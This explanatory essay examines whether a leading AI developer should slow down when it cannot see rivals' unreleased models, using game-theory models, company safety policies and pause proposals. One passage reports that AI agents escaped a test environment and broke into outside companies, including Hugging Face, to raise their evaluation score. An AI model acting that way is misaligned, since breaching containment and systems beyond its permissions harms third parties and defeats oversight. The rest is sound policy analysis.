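# Uncertainty about rivals' progress and whether a frontier AI leader dares to slow down

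## The decision to slow down when rivals' best models are hidden

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A developer that seems to be ahead can continue at full speed or slow down and use some of its lead to make its models safer. It has to choose without knowing how close its rivals are, because every developer keeps its strongest models private for weeks or months and never releases some of them.

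Whether to slow down became a practical question in 2026, when leaders and employees of the main American AI companies began calling for slower development but said no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the textbook game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would prefer mutual restraint. The comparison is incomplete because players in the textbook game know the payoffs and their own position, while an AI leader does not know where it stands relative to its rivals.

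In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT-6 Astra line) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train very large models in the United States. The main Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. All of these comparisons cover only released models.

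### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a frontier model on an enormous amount of text and other data, using a large cluster of chips. They then train it further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for passing tests. Staff often start using the model before training ends. According to Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the company gave employees several snapshots of the model for provisional use during late-stage training, and more and more employees used them.

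At that point the developer has an internal model, which it has trained and may use itself but has not released. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defined "internal deployment" as making a system available only to its developer. Pistillo adds that this exclusivity can be temporary or last for the model's whole life. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider category that covers any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. That makes sense for a regulator worried about accidents, but a competitor trying to work out who is ahead cares about the models that nobody outside the company can try.

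A developer has a good deal of work to do before it can release an internal model to the public. It tests the model for dangerous abilities and usually lets outside testers try it, though some testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) now get days instead of weeks. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) also lists building classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests), designing the product's interface, securing the deployment with cloud partners, and dealing with lawyers and press. The developer also trains the model in skills that customers want but its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides.

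The deployment lag is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to observe it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. When a developer announces a model without releasing it, outsiders learn that it exists but cannot test it. Outsiders also see some results from unreleased models. In 2026, for example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

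Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* roughly estimates how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one. Using a chart of the company's models, he calculated the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026. It averaged about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmark scores. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, likens 8 points on its own version to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but the two versions use different tests, so the comparison is loose. The estimate covers only one company, and it dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, though a small group may well have had it earlier.

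AI companies do not release all their models. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that seemed stronger than its best released model. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called this ordinary practice, since it trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. By November the reasons for withholding models had grown more serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

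It is unclear whether the lag will grow. Half of the 20 AI researchers who clearly addressed the question for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would hold back the full model because it is uneconomical to serve and because rivals could distil it (train their own models on its outputs), and would instead sell cheaper versions they had distilled themselves. Patel expects the gap to widen for other reasons. As progress speeds up, models improve more in the same number of weeks, and preparing a release takes time from the leader's own research. Shorter outside testing and the need for revenue tend to narrow the gap, but not for a model that the developer never intends to sell.

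Disclosure rules still leave developers uncertain about rivals' hidden models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a developer has used its model. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose or make public.

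### What the leader does not know

The lead is the number of months the nearest rival would need to match the leader's best internal model. A leader considering a slowdown needs to know how advanced the rival is now, how fast it is progressing, and how it would react to the slowdown. Discussions of "how big the lead is" tend to treat these as one question, and some arithmetic helps to separate them.

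Suppose the leader is L months ahead. Let r be the rival's future speed, where 1 is its present pace, and let s be the leader's reduced speed on the same scale. After t months the remaining lead is L − (r − s)t, so the rival catches up when t = L / (r − s). If the rival keeps its present pace, a four-month lead lasts four months when the leader stops completely and eight when the leader drops to half the rival's pace. But if the rival reacts to news of a full stop by speeding up by 50%, the lead lasts less than three months. If the rival instead slows to the leader's reduced pace, the lead never runs out.

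The rival's present position is the L in this formula, and its range of plausible values may be too wide to act on. If the leader knows only that it is between one and seven months ahead, a three-month halt might be harmless or might let the rival overtake it. The leader may also be unsure of its own position. In its August report, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability.

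A rival's speed is hard to judge from outside because a hidden model can accelerate its work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product Codex, who said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was unreleased. Astra helped his team bring some plans forward by six months. Anthropic reported a fourfold average productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. This doesn't necessarily mean research went four times as fast, because experiments also take computing power and time. But a rival whose public models look outdated may be accelerating, in which case assuming a constant r in the formula makes the leader's position look better than it is.

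A rival's reaction to a slowdown depends on what it can see. A slowdown is visible if the leader announces a delay, pause or restriction, or if rivals can detect one. For example, Anthropic announced in late November that it had put off its next big training run. A rival that sees a slowdown may treat it as an opening and speed up (pursuit), or it may become more confident that nobody will exploit its own restraint (reassurance). A leader that moves researchers from capabilities to safety without telling anyone avoids provoking pursuit but gives up any chance of reassurance.

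Part of rivals' reaction is automatic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. If so, r falls when s falls, and the leader loses less of its lead by slowing down than the formula implies. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese progress relies on American work, which is disputed.

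### Two rivalries

Competition between American companies and competition between the United States and China are different problems, although the debate often conflates them. Leads between companies have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for about a year after its release, but the next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, on Epoch AI's figures. Both comparisons cover only released models, so the hidden leads could be longer or shorter.

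An American company that stops alone will probably lose first place to another American company before any Chinese developer catches up. If the US government slowed all American companies together, the lead that mattered would be their longer one over Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already require such a slowdown with little preparation.

The ways of observing American and Chinese rivals also differ. American companies hire from the same pool of people, answer to the same legislatures and share some outside testers. China's open-weight releases are easier to inspect than Claude or GPT because anyone can run them, but no common authority could send an inspector to examine what Chinese developers hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats verifying any agreement with authoritarian governments as a serious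 difficulty.

### Why a leader might want to spend its lead

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023. Amodei thinks it made little sense then because no one had a good answer for how to use the extra time. Researchers could learn little about the dangers of models that can deceive or act on their own by studying models too weak to do either. By 2026 they had plenty to study. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, to score better on a security evaluation. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

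Slowing down is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. People who use the term disagree on how much slowing it covers. Amodei says it does not mean halting training. Lifland and colleagues define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a country or in the world, and the first option they list is a temporary mandatory pause.

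A developer can gain time this way only while it stays ahead or its rivals slow down too. Once a rival passes it, the most dangerous model in the world belongs to the rival, and the careful developer's extra months of testing went into a different system. The careful developer also loses influence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a company can push others harder towards better safety practices when it leads, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But he thinks a company that is not leading still has some influence, and safety methods that a slower developer publishes remain useful to a faster one that takes the time to apply them.

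The value of knowing the lead also depends on how much time safety work needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, the United States could not gain enough time on its own, even if it knew exactly how large its lead was. If a year or a few well-used months would be enough, an accurate estimate of the lead would be very useful.

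### The positions and the questions between them

Three answers to the leader's problem dominate the debate:

- **Race as a precaution:** keep full speed because a rival might be close, even without knowing that it is, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (his words appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).
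- **Slow first and in public:** pause before any agreement exists, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, and resume only if negotiation fails and Beijing seems set on racing, which is Lifland's proposal.
- **Disclose first and slow together:** let outsiders verify what each developer is doing, beginning in Amodei's plan with embedded evaluators who have roughly an employee's access, and then agree on common limits.

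Their supporters disagree about facts as well as values, and the factual questions build on one another:

1. How accurately can outsiders estimate a rival's hidden models from public signals, and what else do companies and states find out about each other?
2. Do leaders tend to overestimate their rivals?
3. Would knowing the rival's true position make a race safer, or would the news that it is close make everyone reckless?
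4. How long can progress stay hidden before restraint breaks down?
5. When one side has stopped first, whether a state in the twentieth century or an AI company in 2026, did the others follow, ignore it or speed up?
6. Can a developer disclose its progress credibly without helping its rivals? Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to accelerate their own research.

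## The case for racing as a precaution

A leader that cannot see its rivals' best models might race when no rival is close, which wastes money and cuts into safety work, or slow down when one is close behind and lose the lead. People who favour racing as a precaution think the leader can recover from racing needlessly but might never regain a lost lead. If so, the less a leader knows about its rivals, the stronger its reason to keep going at full speed. Allied scientists reasoned similarly about a German atomic bomb.

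The fear of a permanent loss usually rests on the prospect of AI that speeds up AI research. A developer with such a system might improve it faster than rivals could keep up with, and a state might turn a brief technical lead into lasting military superiority. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the extreme case, in which the first side to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do all human cognitive work) dominates the other completely and second place is worth almost nothing.

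Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War, stated the trade-off most bluntly in a strategy memo that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to 9 January 2026. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he also told commanders to measure how quickly they adopt AI and to treat that speed as decisive. The Department of War (2026) gave the memo's main projects six months to produce a first demonstration. Hegseth was writing about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not how fast companies train it, but he weighed the risks as precautionary racers do.

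Other politicians apply the argument to AI development as a whole. Vice President Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both men in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, but reject the argument. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when the heads of the main AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused and described AI as a contest with China. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

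Outside government, the American Enterprise Institute argued in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. It cited a plan announced by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks because he thought winning the race required it. Amodei is more divided: he wrote in September that not building AI "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in the same sentence that building it too fast is reckless.

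People who make these arguments think the United States should race whether China is one month behind or ten.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when uncertainty favours speed. Suppose the leader is considering a two-month halt that would cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points. Its best guess is that it is four months ahead, and its uncertainty about that lead follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), whose standard deviation measures the curve's width. Disaster counts as a loss of 100, and losing the lead as a loss of 50.

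The halt is then worth 2 (2% of 100). The expected loss from halting is 50 times the probability that the rival passes the leader during those two months. A rival that keeps its present pace will pass only if it is less than two months behind today.

| Best guess of the lead | Standard deviation | Chance the rival passes | Expected cost of the halt | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1 month | 2.3% | 1.1 | 2 |
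| 4 months | 3 months | 16% | 8.1 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 68% | 34 | 2 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 26% | 13 | 2 |

In the first row, the leader is about 95% sure that its lead is between two and six months, and it should slow down. In the second, it has the same best guess but is much less sure, and it should race. Racing becomes the better choice when the rival's chance of passing the leader reaches 4%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 months in the leader's estimate of its lead. It is hard to be that precise about a model the leader has never seen, which supports the case for racing as a precaution.

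The last two rows show the opposite effect. A leader that thinks it is only a month ahead runs less risk from the halt when it is less certain, because a wider curve puts more weight on cases in which the halt changes nothing. With a standard deviation of three months, there is a 37% chance that the rival is already ahead and another 37% chance that it is more than two months behind. On these numbers the leader should still race, since 13 is well above 2, but uncertainty has weakened its reason for doing so. Uncertainty strengthens the case for racing mainly when a leader believes it has a comfortable lead but isn't sure. Even then, with a best guess of four months, the chance that the rival passes the leader peaks at about 16% and falls slowly once the standard deviation exceeds three months.

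The harm from losing the lead matters at least as much as the uncertainty. In the second row, the leader should slow down if that harm is less than about 12, an eighth of the harm from a disaster. Some of the simplifications make halting look better than it is. For instance, if the leader's extra safety work is useless once a rival is in front, the benefit in the second row falls from 2 to 1.5. Others make sprinting look better than it is, above all the assumption that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's.

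### Rivals in company safety policies

AI companies have written versions of this reasoning into their safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old pledge was looser than many people thought, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, as Karnofsky (2026) points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

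The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

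An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model capable enough to automate AI research, and it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment lapses if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. That delay would last until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good as theirs.

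The words "clear evidence" put the burden of proof on the case for slowing down. Anthropic has no obligation to delay if it is four months ahead but cannot show it, and it acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also has no obligation to delay if a careless rival is known to be close. Anthropic softened this in April 2026. The July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the clause about the lead but adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which lets it stop under uncertainty without committing it to do so.

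The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. If a rival develops or releases a highly capable system "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

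So an unseen rival releases Anthropic from its promise to delay, while OpenAI's policy requires it to keep its safeguards as they are because it can't confirm anything about the rival. Unlike Anthropic's clause, though, OpenAI's is mostly about protections around a model, and a company can keep all of those while training its next model as fast as it can.

### When everyone shares the disaster

The worked example treats losing the lead and suffering a disaster as separate events, each with its own penalty. But an AI system that escaped human control could harm everyone, whoever built it. A developer would be better off losing to a careful rival than winning with a system that ruins both. One might expect the prospect of a large enough shared disaster to frighten both sides into slowing down.

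Tan argues that it won't. The model has two identical players, and the first to deploy AGI ends the game. Let V be the value of a safe system, I the cost of building it, p the probability that it is safe and D the damage to each player if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- **Deploying first:** pV − (1 − p)D − I
- **Letting the rival deploy:** −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/p, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", in which both players rush to deploy a system that each expects to do more harm than good.

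For example, let p be 80%, I be 4 and D be 100. A player will rush once the system is worth 5, although deploying it makes sense only above 30. Doubling the damage to 200 raises the threshold for sensible deployment to 55, but players still rush at 5, so the range of values in which they rush when they shouldn't deploy gets wider. Sharing the value would help. With the original damage, if a treaty gave the loser about 45% of it, neither side would rush until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

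The cancellation depends on which scenarios Tan compares. In the second line, the rival deploys at the same moment with an equally risky system, so waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. Neither line covers the case where both sides wait another six months and the eventual system is safer. Tan argues that the race is already under way and each side should take the other's acceleration as given. That may be a fair description of two developers about to deploy, but it assumes the rival is about to deploy, which is what the leader doesn't know. Tan accepts that a leader with reliable proof that its rival is far from ready could go back to weighing drawbacks and benefits in the ordinary way. He also thinks that uncertainty about the rival pushes developers to deploy early, though the equations have no term for that uncertainty.

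*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, these companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing is each side's better choice whatever the other does, and that stops being true once the shared risk is high enough.

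Suppose a developer still loses 100 in a disaster and 50 if its rival wins, but gains 50 if it wins, and both sides get zero if nobody builds the system. A developer that races while its rival holds back gains 50 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, so racing alone is better than holding back only if the risk of disaster is below one in three. Above that, a developer should hold back if its rival does. It should still race if its rival races, because that gives it a chance of coming first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer to hold back together, but each will do so only if it trusts the other. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold drops from one in three to one in ten.

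In a stag hunt, the leader's decision depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. With the original numbers and a 40% risk of disaster, the leader should hold back if it is at least 75% sure that the rival will too. With a 50% risk, it need only be 50% sure. If it has no confidence that the rival will hold back, as Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause implies, it should race at any level of risk. Below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues find a similar split in a game between two countries with the same information. The countries tend to accelerate if the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

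Roussel and colleagues go further and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two states each decide once, either to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins, or to pause. The chance of winning depends on how far ahead a state is and on how uncertain the technology is. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

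- **Preemption:** both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Trust:** between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Safe harmony:** above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the technological uncertainty (in this model, doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all) lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

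When one state is well ahead, the model produces an outcome called subversion, in which the leader pauses although the laggard races. For example, a leader with an 88% chance of winning if both sides behave alike has a 62% chance if it pauses alone, but pausing removes the risk of catastrophe whenever it wins. Pausing is then better for the leader if a catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, while the laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. So the leader can have a selfish reason to slow down even when it is certain that its rival won't, contrary to the argument for racing as a precaution.

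This result depends on the generous assumption that a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first and that, if it does, its system will be perfectly safe. A pause that removed only a few points of risk, as in the worked example, would be worth much less. Each state in the model also knows the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium more attractive, whereas Tan expects it to encourage racing, but neither has modelled it. The worked example suggests that Tan could be right about a leader with a comfortable lead, and Roussel and colleagues about developers who are nearly level.

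### Whether speed helps the racer

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects that these arguments often skip a step. People can race even when going fast isn't good for them, so the fact that they are racing doesn't show that it is. Grace compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. None of them knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities haul theirs is a poor reason to go faster. She thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination.

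Arbel and Tokson dispute the idea that a lost lead is permanent. They argue that AI development has no finish line and that knowledge spreads so quickly that a leader's advances often help its competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet, but rivals learned from the release alone that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If leads are this short-lived, the loss from falling behind is far smaller than the 50 used in the worked example, and slowing down may be right even under wide uncertainty about rivals' progress.

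Their examples are mostly about released models, however. Outsiders cannot query a model that never leaves the company, so they would have to steal it, hire away the people who built it or rediscover its methods. Arbel and Tokson also allow for one route to a durable lead, an AI system that keeps improving itself at an exponential rate. They doubt this will happen because returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. Internal models already save their developers months on some projects, but that doesn't show that the gains compound. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with the racers that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances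 also matter.

One answer racers can give Grace is that the other city will bring in its horse regardless, and any soldiers inside will sack both cities. On Tan's account, a small chance of controlling the outcome is then better than none. This argument works only if the rival would go ahead whatever the leader did. Tan makes the same assumption in his model, which is why the disaster cancels out there.

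The other answer is that the leader would handle the technology more safely than its rival. Tan calls the resulting incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the damage from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe system. If a developer in the earlier example puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 10, which is more than the cost of building the system, so it would deploy first even if the system were otherwise worthless. Here the developer hurries more when the potential disaster is worse, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest motive to race. Tan attributes this way of thinking to Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. If each developer believes it is the safest, they all speed up, though at most one can be right.

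## The case for slowing first and in public

People who want the leader to slow down first think its actions affect what the rival does. Supporters of racing assume that China won't pause whatever the United States does, so an American pause only wastes time. But a leader that waits for proof of its rival's goodwill may never get it, because the rival is waiting for the same from the leader.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Semafor). In December 2026 Lifland argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group's *AI 2040* describes its preferred deal, Plan A, in which the world would delay superintelligence until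 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread perhaps a single year of development over about a decade. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which is a complete and permanent pause.

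If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while looking for ways to slow China down. A precautionary racer assumes from the start that China will race, whereas Lifland wants to find out first. But under Plan B the leader faces its original problem again, because it can't judge how slowly it can safely go without knowing roughly how close China is.

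### How much room the leader has

Slowing down first makes sense only if the leader can withstand being wrong about its rival. Jervis (1978) explains why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Two states that would both prefer restraint may therefore arm anyway, because each fears that the other will.

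Jervis thought the strength of this fear depended mainly on what a state would lose if it held back and the other side didn't. If it could bear the loss, it could wait to see what its rival did and then respond. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued similarly that the country's margin of safety was large enough for it to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

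Amodei is closer to the opponents on this point. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. The average gap of seven months between released American and Chinese models gives this some support, at least for the United States as a whole. A single American company has less room to slow down because its American competitors are much closer than its Chinese ones.

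A leader can also overlook one of its options. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Tan's model of the AGI race also leaves out the case where neither side deploys, since the rival is always about to deploy.

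Jervis describes another mistake that keeps races going. Governments that see their own weapons as purely defensive tend to assume their rivals agree, so they take any build-up in response as proof of aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". American officials who regard their own racing as a precaution could misread Chinese acceleration in the same way.

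### Osgood's arms race in reverse

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood argued that the superpowers were stuck in a waiting game, each doing nothing while trying to force concessions from the other. He proposed that one of them end it by taking a series of conciliatory steps, a strategy he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules. The side that goes first announces each step publicly before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other side to reciprocate. It takes bigger risks only as the opponent responds, but keeps up its initiatives for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't reciprocate at first. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, yet large and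 indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 is the usual example.

### When a pause is convincing

Osgood insisted that the steps be sincere, but a rival can't observe sincerity. It can only judge how likely an insincere leader would be to take the same step.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is sincere, meaning the leader will keep holding back as long as the rival does. An insincere leader wants the rival to slow down so that the leader can pull further ahead. Suppose also that 60% of sincere leaders pause, while the rest are too afraid of being exploited, and that 20% of insincere leaders pause. Out of 100 leaders, 50 are sincere and 30 of those pause, as do 10 of the 50 insincere ones. Sincere leaders therefore account for 30 of the 40 pauses, so seeing a pause raises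 the rival's estimate that the leader is sincere to 75%.

Now suppose the leader can announce a pause and secretly keep working on an internal model. Insincere leaders then give up much less by announcing a pause, so half of them do it. Of every 55 announced pauses, 30 come from sincere leaders, so the rival's belief that the leader is sincere reaches only 55%.

| Insincere leaders that pause | Rival's belief after a pause | Rival's belief if there is no pause |
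| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 92% | 30% |
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 55% | 44% |

In the earlier stag hunt with a 40% risk of disaster, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that the other will. A pause that is hard to fake makes the rival just confident enough to hold back, but one that is easy to fake leaves it only 55% sure, so it keeps racing. The last column shows that a sincere leader that keeps going looks more like an insincere one, a drawback of precautionary racing that its supporters rarely consider.

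Insincere leaders would pause less often because they give up more by pausing. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that players can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why trustworthy players should be more willing. Both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type would gain from exploiting the other side, so it gives up that gain when it cooperates.

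In Kydd's model the players meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can be smaller or larger than those of the second. If the first stakes are very low, hostile players cooperate too, so that they can betray a trusting partner when more is at stake. If the first stakes are very high, even benign players don't dare to cooperate. Somewhere in between, only benign players cooperate, so each player learns whether the other is benign. Kydd concluded that this middle range always exists, however little the players trust each other at first, and that deeper mistrust only means starting with smaller stakes.

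Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst of each other, doubt that costly signals can reassure rivals in practice. Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They secretly assigned each player payoffs that made the player either benign or hostile, and told players how likely their partner was to be benign. Costlier signals were more credible. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves came from benign players. When the first-round stakes were double the second-round stakes, nearly 85% did. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts.

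The players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, though. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may behave differently from governments, but the conditions favored the theory because the players knew the exact payoffs and saw each other's moves. The United States and China have neither advantage, so a pause would probably shift Chinese beliefs by less than the table suggests.

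Lifland's pause is also a large first step for two countries that trust each other so little. Stopping all research and development would be a big enough sacrifice to signal good intentions, but on Kydd's account a benign country may not dare to risk so much at the start. A smaller step would be easier to take but would do less for Lifland's other aim, which is to gain time. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

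### The race to the top

Amodei also wants the leader to set an example, but he thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He relies instead on a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition makes others adopt them. The company publishes safety methods that others can use and detailed analyses of risks that help the public oversee the industry.

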